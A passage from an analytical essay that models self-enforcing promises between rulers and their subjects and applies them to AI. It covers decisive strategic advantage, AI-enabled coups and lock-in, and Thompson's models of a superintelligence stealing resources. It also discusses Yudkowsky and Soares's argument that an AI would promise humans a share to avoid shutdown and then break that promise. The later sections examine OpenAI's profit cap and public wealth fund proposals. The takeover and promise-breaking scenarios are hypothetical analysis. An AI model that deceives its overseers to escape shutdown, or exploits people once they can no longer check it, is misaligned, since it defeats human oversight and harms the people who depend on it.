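A generous ruler will also have successors. In Vanberg's experiment, people gave no extra weight to a promise that someone else had made, and a new ruler might treat his predecessor's promises the same way. He might feel more bound than the students in the experiment did, since he inherits an office along with the promises. But if each ruler has an 80 percent chance of being generous, the chance that five in a row will be is only about 33 percent, and people who cannot survive without the payments need every ruler to be generous. A ruler who cares what happens to them after his death could do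 more for them by giving them leverage over his successors than by paying them himself.

Finally, power may change the person who holds it. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, the estimated chance that a leader would take the extra money in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 to 39 percent as his power grew. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes another experiment, in which half of the 206 participants learned that they would be the "boss" of a group task. It attributes the corrupting effect to growing narcissism. Both experiments were too short to show what decades of unchecked rule would do, but they give subjects a reason not to assume that a ruler will be as generous in power as he was before he won it.

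The argument that a ruler can be generous at little sacrifice to himself is a reason to trust his motives, which is separate from any reason to trust his incentives. Subjects can judge his incentives by working out what he would lose if they stopped cooperating. His motives are harder to judge, because an opportunist would also keep his promises while they had leverage. They would learn more from how he treats people who already have no leverage, such as prisoners or refugees, unless he treats them well to impress someone he still needs.

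## Would a decisive AI advantage be a last period?

Rulers have always needed people to grow food, collect taxes and carry weapons, so few have escaped their subjects' leverage entirely. Several writers argue that artificial intelligence could free a ruler from this dependence. If they are right, the last period would come when machines took over the remaining work, even if he and his subjects lived together for centuries afterwards. The argument has four premises:

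1. AI can replace the labour, taxes, soldiers and officials that subjects now provide.
2. No rival state, inner circle or other audience has leverage over whoever controls the AI.
3. The subjects' leverage will never return.
4. The ruler pays only when paying profits him.

If all four premises are true, no promise that falls due afterwards is self-enforcing. L is zero and will stay zero, so the condition T ≤ δL rules out any transfer. A ruler might still pay out of goodwill, which is a reason to doubt the fourth premise. The other three premises concern what AI can do and who controls it. They may be only partly true, in which case the ruler would still keep smaller promises.

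### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may also have to be safe from present and future attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes permanence in its definition, under which the holder can get what it wants and keep that position indefinitely.

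Bostrom's term describes a ruler's position towards his rivals. Three works from 2025 examine his position towards his subjects. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and economies need people to function. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Kulveit and colleagues expect this dependence to fade without anyone seizing power, as companies and states that replace people outcompete those that do not.

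Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give two reasons why powerful organisations care about ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power. Once AI earns the income, the first reason disappears, and people without money find it hard to press their demands. A coup has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI systems loyal to one leader could do their work instead.

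### What subjects provide

Taxes on labour are the largest source of government revenue, and Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite research showing that revenue falls as automation spreads. They propose taxing the use of AI. This would repair the government's budget, but it would also make the government depend on AI companies for revenue instead of on its citizens' wages. Irwin and colleagues therefore want governments to pass the tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens.

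Oil states show how governments behave when they do not need to tax most of their people. Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

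Oil revenue therefore allows a ruler to neglect his subjects but does not ensure that he will. Irwin and colleagues list Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who argue that rulers' policies depend on the threats they see to their power. If so, even a ruler with plenty of oil may share the revenue when he fears his subjects. A government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from its subjects.

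AI can replace some kinds of work much sooner than others. In 2025, Drago and Laine cited a finding that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but mines, power grids and armies still depend on people. Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions, sceptical managers and a shortage of capable robots to slow the change.

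These bottlenecks are the best reason to doubt that AI will soon make subjects unnecessary, but they may protect only the people who work in them. Suppose the ruler's income depends on ten essential jobs, and machines now do nine of them. If the workers in the tenth job can still cost him 60 by stopping, he will pay them up to 54. The people who used to do the other nine jobs cannot cost him anything. The remaining workers could strike on their behalf, but they would have to give something up for others, like the merchants whom a ruler had not cheated. The ruler also has a strong incentive to automate the tenth job next.

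### Rivals who are nearly as strong

A ruler who no longer needs his subjects may still fear other states. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would give a state a decisive military advantage only if two conditions were met. The state's military power would have to grow extremely fast, since otherwise rivals could keep up with AI of their own. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes the second condition as reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level, which would be technically very demanding.

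Katzke and Futerman expect that a state that sees a rival nearing a decisive advantage would consider sabotage, or even a limited attack on data centres, before the rival gains it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that current cybersecurity cannot stop a state from stealing a rival's models, and that an AI capable of overpowering today's militaries might not overpower a military whose own AI is only slightly worse.

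The answer to these objections depends on how fast AI improves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that in a rapid "intelligence explosion" a lead of months could be decisive. Several American and Chinese companies now develop leading models, and the best downloadable models are some months behind the best commercial ones. A gap of months hardly matters if progress is steady, but if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the same gap could separate human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

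The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in the online discussion that followed *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). He thought a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent if its assets suddenly became far more valuable than everything else. If the change were slow, he thought other people would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to fall under its control.

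But strong rivals protect themselves, not necessarily the ruler's subjects. A foreign power with nuclear weapons can deter the ruler from attacking it, but it has little reason to punish him for cutting a pension at home. The earlier condition for paying pensioners while lenders watch, T ≤ δsL, applies here too. If a foreign rival takes the lenders' place, L may be huge, but s, the added risk that the rival reacts to the broken promise, is close to zero.

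Gradual progress could therefore end every ruler's need for his own subjects while leaving each ruler unable to defeat the others, so a last period at home does not require a decisive advantage over rivals. Competition between states might speed this up. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence and administration to fall behind those that rely on AI, and so to come under pressure to copy them.

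### Leaving, and staying close to power

Competition between several AI powers might still help people who can move between them. If a ruler breaks his promise, his subjects can take their skills elsewhere, and a rival may offer better terms to attract them. But this works only while their skills are worth having. Drago and Laine expect countries to admit fewer immigrants once AI does the work, because the economic benefits of immigration would disappear. Rulers who no longer need subjects lose nothing when their own leave and have no reason to compete for anyone else's.

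The people who run the AI systems have more leverage, because the ruler still needs someone to maintain the data centres, supervise the models and hold the passwords. Suppose he loses 60 per period if they refuse to work, and he has promised them 20 and the public 30. If they treat a breach of either promise as a breach against themselves, he will keep both, since the total of 50 is below the limit of 54.

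However, he can offer the insiders 35 to ignore what happens to the public. They gain 15, he saves 15, and the new promise is also self-enforcing. They may refuse because they care about the public or because they expect to lose their own leverage later. They have good reason to expect this if AI systems can take over their jobs too. They would then be in the same position as Myerson's captains once their leader could replace them at no cost.

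### Could the loss be permanent?

Machines break down, technology spreads and empires fall, so subjects who have lost their leverage may one day regain it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines whether AI could prevent this. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. A dominant institution could store its goals in many places, use error correction to stop them from changing, and consult fresh copies of its original AI systems when it was unsure what to do. It could also watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival. The paper concludes that such an institution could last for at least millions of years.

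This is a claim about what would be possible, and it assumes that the institution already has uncontested economic and military dominance. It also assumes that developers could make AI reliably pursue the goals they intended, which nobody yet knows how to do. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if they failed, misaligned AI might take power instead. The subjects would then have a different ruler but might have no more leverage than before.

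Even a small chance of recovery can matter to a patient ruler. Suppose the subjects have no leverage now, but in each period there is a chance g that it returns for good, at its old level of 60. They will remember whether he kept paying in the meantime and will never cooperate again if he did not. He then keeps paying them as long as

T ≤ δgL/(1 − δ(1 − g)).

| Chance that leverage returns, g | Largest transfer meanwhile, δ = 0.9 | Largest transfer meanwhile, δ = 0.99 |
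|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 54 |
| 5% | 19 | 50 |
| 1% | 5 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At δ = 0.9, the ruler keeps the promise of 30 only if g is at least about 11 percent. A ruler with δ = 0.99 would pay almost 30 even if g were only 1 percent. But he would also gain from making recovery less likely. Paying 30 every period costs him 3,000 in present value, so if surveillance that reduces g to zero costs less than that, he will choose it instead.

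### Thompson's case for restraint

Economists have long studied how weak people can restrain strong ones. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies their models to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. In Thompson's example, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which it can buy or steal from the people who own it. He argues that catastrophe requires three conditions at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI does not care about the future.

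He begins with an AI that governments can still punish by fining it or cutting off its electricity. It trades honestly if the penalty for theft is worse for it than paying for the zinc, and if imposing that penalty would hurt people less than letting the theft pass. He then assumes that the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals that people can move to. This AI takes only some of their zinc, because taking everything would drive them to a rival and reduce what it could take later.

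In the third case, people have nowhere to go. The AI still leaves them something, like Olson's stationary bandit, because people who lose everything produce less. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in one period, s what it gets in each later period after output has fallen, and M the smaller amount it could take every period without discouraging production. Restraint pays if

S − M ≤ δ(S − s).

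This is the condition for a self-enforcing promise in different symbols. If S is 100, M is 70 and s is 40, an AI with a discount factor of at least 0.5 leaves people 30 per period, because taking it would reduce the total by 60 in every later period. Thompson thinks an AI would easily meet this condition, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

But the AI's patience protects people only if their output matters to it. Suppose it builds its own mines and can collect 95 even when people stop working. Then S − s falls from 60 to 5, so at δ = 0.9 it will leave them at most 4.5. If it can collect the full 100 without them, it will leave them nothing, however patient it is. The chance to flee to a rival also protects people only if their output matters to the AI, since the threat of losing that output deters it.

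In Thompson's last case, the AI has no interest in future periods. People respond by producing only enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay before they make it. It will pay if the later trade, after discounting, is worth at least as much as ignoring people. For example, if trade is worth 70 and ignoring people is worth 40, the AI pays in advance when its discount factor for the delay is at least 40/70, or about 0.57. If the AI can use its time to dig its own zinc, ignoring people may be worth 70 or more, and then it has no reason to pay.

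Thompson replies that even an AI that is better than people at every job might leave some jobs to them, because its computing power has more valuable uses. Economists call this comparative advantage. It could keep human labour worth something for a long time, but perhaps not enough to live on. If the ruler in the running example can build a machine that does his subjects' work for 5 per period, their work saves him at most 5. That is less than their cost of 10, so comparative advantage does not secure them a transfer they would accept.

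Thompson also considers an AI that needs no human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, though it might do great damage in pursuing its own goals, and people might then pay it to stop. But they would need something it wanted, and it would have to keep its side of the bargain. An indifferent AI might let people who grow their own food keep doing so, but it would not go on paying a pension. His models give good reason to reject the idea that power alone leads to theft, but every model after the one in which people can punish the AI relies on people having something it wants.

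### A bargain with a future superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a promise much like the ruler's in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*. An AI that humans can still shut down offers them a large share of the universe's resources if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Humans would have leverage when they made the bargain but none when the AI was due to keep its side. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the treaties that European powers broke once Native nations could no longer resist, a point they call the last round of the game.

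They see no practical reason for the AI to pay, because nobody could punish it. In Thompson's account, the AI restrains itself because it wants what people will produce next year. The two accounts therefore differ mainly on whether people would have anything left to withhold.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the AI would value keeping its word as an end in itself. In their account, evolution gave people a general dislike of cheating because this was simpler than an instinct to keep promises only when doing so benefited them. They think training is unlikely to give an AI the same dislike. They accept that weaker AIs may keep bargains but expect that a superintelligence would not. Good behaviour by today's models is therefore poor evidence against their view, but they have no direct evidence for it either, since nobody has built a superintelligence.

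A promise may be binding even without the threat of punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Their institute proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Neither can cheat the other, because each has proved in advance that the other will cooperate.

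People cannot read an AI this way, let alone the more capable system it may become. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it does not. The buyer should be at least 80 percent sure that the car works, and the seller's assurance does not help if sellers of broken cars give the same one. So even an honest AI cannot get the bargain unless people find a way to tell it apart from a dishonest one.

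### A person in command of AI

A human ruler who commands AI may have the goodwill that Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect in a machine. He may also be more cautious. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the constraints that stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not stop an artificial system. Most people would not bet all they own on a 50 percent chance of doubling it. Suppose a ruler could double his income by attacking his last rival, but would lose everything if the rival retaliated successfully. An AI that valued income in proportion to its amount would attack whenever its chance of success exceeded 50 percent. A human ruler would probably want much better odds, so rivals could deter him with weaker forces.

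On the other hand, a ruler whose power depends on AI keeps it only while the AI obeys him. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would require very rapid AI progress, and that developers are most likely to lose control of their systems when progress is that fast. A ruler who wins a race for that advantage and sincerely means to keep his promises might therefore not control whether they are kept.

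If he does keep control, the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* could preserve a promise as well as a dictatorship. *AGI and Lock-in* includes, among its examples of goals an institution could preserve, that people should always make major decisions democratically. A ruler could likewise build a system that pays his subjects and that he could not change. But he would have to want to bind himself, or his subjects would have to insist while they still had leverage. They would also need to be able to check that he had no hidden way to switch the system off.

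### Leverage that falls slowly or all at once

Suppose AI reduces the subjects' leverage by 6 a year, from 60 to zero, and each year everyone expects the current level to last. At δ = 0.9, the ruler pays the promised 30 for five years. In the sixth year, leverage is 30 and he will pay at most 27, so he breaks the promise while his subjects still have half their original leverage. They can accept smaller payments for a few years, but once leverage falls to 6 he will not even cover their cost of working.

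If everyone knows this timetable from the start, the promise of regular payments fails immediately. The subjects will not work in year ten, when leverage is at 6, so by backward induction the promise fails in every earlier year too. A sudden breakthrough whose date nobody can predict does less damage beforehand. Unless the yearly chance of it is high, the ruler keeps paying in full until it happens.

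But a slow and visible decline gives the subjects time to demand wealth or political control while the ruler still needs them. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, the ruler could buy peace if the subjects' power declined evenly over six periods, but not if it vanished at once.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment. He argues that they describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, even though people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. He thinks the greatest disruption may come from conflict over advanced AI before it arrives. The game supports this view, since the expectation of future weakness can be enough to end cooperation today.

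Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice what is happening, companies that profit from replacing them will use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so resistance will become harder as the need for it becomes clearer. On the timetable above, subjects who wait for a missed payment before they resist would start with only half their original leverage.

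## Promises to share AI wealth now on offer

AI companies and American politicians are offering the public a share of the wealth that AI may create. They are making these offers while the public still has leverage, because no company or government yet has a decisive AI advantage. Whether an offer is kept will depend on when payment is due and who could punish a breach at that time.

### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

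OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later needed more money than a charity could raise, so it set up a company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) announced that the company's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it owed to investors and employees.

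The nonprofit would have collected this money only after OpenAI had become immensely profitable, when outsiders might have found it hardest to make the company pay. The announcement left room for OpenAI to change the arrangement as the world changed. In it, OpenAI also predicted lower caps for later investors, and a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as putting the cap in "single digits" by 2021. But OpenAI negotiated these caps privately with each investor, and by 2023 the rules had changed so that the 100-fold cap would rise over time.

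In October 2025, OpenAI removed the caps altogether when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Breaking this promise was unlikely to frighten away investors, whose money OpenAI needed most, because they stood to gain from it. They were like lenders who welcome a pension cut because it leaves more money to repay them.

Before the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit held about 2 percent of the equity and the right to all profits above the caps, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change. In return for giving up that right, it now has 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. It will also receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how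 many extra shares, or what the old caps were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair.

The table uses invented figures to show what is at stake. Suppose the old caps allowed investors and employees $1,000 billion in total. The table leaves out the extra shares, the nonprofit's earlier 2 percent and any later dilution.

| Value the company eventually creates ($ billion) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
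|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 260 |
| 1,351 | 351 | 351 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,600 |

Under the new arrangement, the nonprofit owns something valuable now but would get a smaller share of an enormous success. It does better than it would have under the cap if OpenAI is moderately successful, and worse if OpenAI is as successful as the cap's designers had imagined. The extra shares would reduce that shortfall by an unknown amount.

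### What the attorneys general obtained

A state's attorney general can sue a charity for straying from its mission, but members of the public generally cannot. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business and concentrate on philanthropy. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California objected, and OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model.

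The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is an enforceable contract, which a sovereign's subjects lack. A court in San Francisco settles any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter.

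Not For Private Gain considers the outcome much better than the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Almost all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to restrain themselves. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes another critic, Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

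The attorneys general did more to preserve the nonprofit's control than its claim on future profits, since neither restored the cap. Still, OpenAI changed its plans because two officials could take it to court. They answer to the voters of two states rather than to humanity as a whole, and their leverage will last only as long as OpenAI has to obey American courts.

### Proposals for public wealth funds

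In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a public wealth fund that would invest in AI and pay dividends to citizens. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that the paper also suggested safety nets that would start automatically and taxes on automation. On the web page that introduces the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the ideas exploratory and invites others to choose among them, so it promised the public very little that it could later break.

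OpenAI did promise to fund research on these ideas, and its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects that August. OpenAI kept this promise, but the promise was small and fell due within months, so it is poor evidence of whether OpenAI would keep a promise to make a large transfer decades later.

OpenAI has reportedly made a more concrete offer in private. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes talks with the White House about donating 1 to 5 percent of the company to a public fund. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth about $150 per American.

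Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own policy ideas in October 2025, including sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power and help for workers displaced by automation. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was staying out of the proposal to donate shares. Like most of OpenAI's ideas, Anthropic's would create no obligation until a government passed a law.

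Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger transfer. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. Each would have to issue a public fund enough new shares to own half the company, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. If it later issued 20 more to other people, it would owe the fund another 20.

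A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. With exactly half the votes, it could block shareholder decisions but not pass them alone. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion (Newsday, 2026). An annual payout of 5 percent would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. When Sanders released the text in June 2026, Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

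President Donald Trump has also shown interest in public ownership. In 2025 he ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, and his government has since taken stakes in Intel and several other companies (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). In June 2026, Trump said that AI executives should give something back and that the public would become "very rich". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes him describing public ownership as a partnership. At the start of November, Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, wrote that Trump was still considering government stakes in AI companies.

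### Payment now, ownership now and payment later

| Promise or proposal | Type | When money would reach the public | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research grants | Payment now | From August 2026 | Hardly anyone needs to |
| OpenAI nonprofit's 26% stake | Ownership now | When the nonprofit spends income from its shares or sells them | Attorneys general and courts |
| OpenAI's reported gift of 1–5% | Ownership now, if completed | Unknown | The government, as a shareholder |
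| Sanders's fund | Ownership now, if Congress passes it | Whenever Congress approves a payout | The commission, courts and voters |
| OpenAI's original profit cap | Payment later | After returns passed the caps | Attorneys general, before OpenAI removed it |
| Nonprofit's extra OpenAI shares | Payment later | After a tenfold rise in the share price | Attorneys general and courts |
| Future taxes on AI | Payment later | After a government passes them | Tax authorities and courts |

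The large transfers are all promises to pay later. Even a share given out now is mostly a claim on future income. The people who run a company can refuse to pay dividends, or move its best assets into another company that they own. Shareholders can usually prevent this because courts will hear their complaints and the police will enforce the courts' decisions. If the company no longer had to obey the courts or the police, its shares would be as worthless as the charters that Richard II granted to the rebels of 1381 and then revoked.

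Suppose the public owns shares that pay 30 per period, starting now. At δ = 0.9, the shares are worth 300 if the payments last forever. If there is a 10 percent chance each period that the public will permanently lose the power to enforce its rights, they are worth only about 158. Selling them early would not avoid this loss if buyers saw the same danger. The sellers would also need to put the proceeds somewhere the company could not reach.

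Ownership still has an advantage over a promise of money later, because shareholders can vote to replace directors or block a dangerous plan while courts still enforce those votes. A public owner that waited for dividends and never voted would waste much of this leverage.

Public ownership also adds a second promise, that the government will pass on what it receives from the company. Sanders's bill authorises Congress to pay out 5 percent of the fund's value each year but does not oblige it to. The bill cites Alaska's oil fund as a model. Alaska's annual payment fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, partly because legislators there decide how much to pay. The second promise therefore depends on elections, in which citizens can vote out legislators who pay too little.

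A government with a large income from AI shares might also depend less on its citizens. Kyrylenko objects that public stakes would concentrate more power in Washington, and Zuckerman suggests that a fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition. If the government owned half of a company, a rule that cut the company's value by 100 would cost the government 50. It would then have a reason to overlook harm to the people it was supposed to protect.

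### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Concern for its reputation may lead a company to keep a promise that no court can enforce. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause AI development even if its competitors carried on. Those commitments concerned safety rather than the transfer of wealth, but the case is a test of whether a public pledge can hold an AI company to a costly course of action.

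Anthropic decided it could drop the pledge despite the likely damage to its reputation among people who had relied on it. Customers or employees who objected could leave, but the public had no contract to enforce. Competition can make a promise harder to keep without increasing the penalty for breaking it. It could weaken a promise to share wealth in a similar way, since a company that gives away half its profits has less to spend to keep up with rivals that give away nothing.

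The withdrawn pledge shows that a company can revise a prominent commitment years before it has anything like a decisive advantage. OpenAI, by contrast, had to bargain over its restructuring because it had made its promises through a charity that the state could supervise. A single withdrawn pledge cannot show how often AI companies break their word, especially since the pledges they keep attract less attention.

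### Can the powerful write a social contract in advance?

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political scientist Andrew Hall (2026) doubts that AI companies can settle in advance how to share the wealth from AI. He argues that affected groups usually extract social contracts from the powerful. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal in the 1930s under pressure from strikers, pension campaigners and the populist senator Huey Long. Hall compares the companies' proposals to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun, because the people who may lose their jobs have not yet organised to bargain.

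He also expects their demands to go far beyond what the companies now propose. He stresses that nobody knows whether AI will cause mass unemployment, so he wants companies to share data that would help the public see what is happening. Companies could also commit to sharing profits and compensating workers only if unemployment rises past an agreed level, which would avoid an expensive response to a crisis that never comes.

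But under such a trigger, payment would fall due after many workers had lost their jobs, and with them the power to strike. Like the subjects in the earlier example of slowly falling leverage, they might by then be too weak to make anyone pay. Hall's trigger would have to be written into law, and workers would have to get that law passed before they needed the money.

Companies can reply that early promises help create the organised public that Hall thinks is missing. OpenAI's nonprofit mission gave two attorneys general grounds to intervene and gave critics a standard to judge the company by. Sanders's bill quotes OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for public funds as an argument for taking half of their stock. A company that proposes to share its wealth may therefore help others demand more than it intended to give, provided they act while they still have leverage.

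Public support for sharing AI wealth looks strong but may be shallow. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey of 1,690 adults about a forced transfer of half of AI companies' stock. The wording of the questions may have affected the result. Hall cites an April 2026 poll in which at most 1 percent of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue. A politician loses little by ignoring a popular policy if few of its supporters base their vote on it.

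Hall expects this to change if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. He cites estimates that each additional point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Workers could then gain leverage as voters while losing it as employees, and might get a better deal by waiting. In their accounts of disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine instead expect the vote to lose its force once governments no longer need citizens' work or taxes. Both predictions could be right if voters' leverage rises during the first wave of job losses and falls later. In that case, the best time to demand shares and enforceable rights would be during the backlash Hall predicts, while officials, soldiers and courts still depend on the public.
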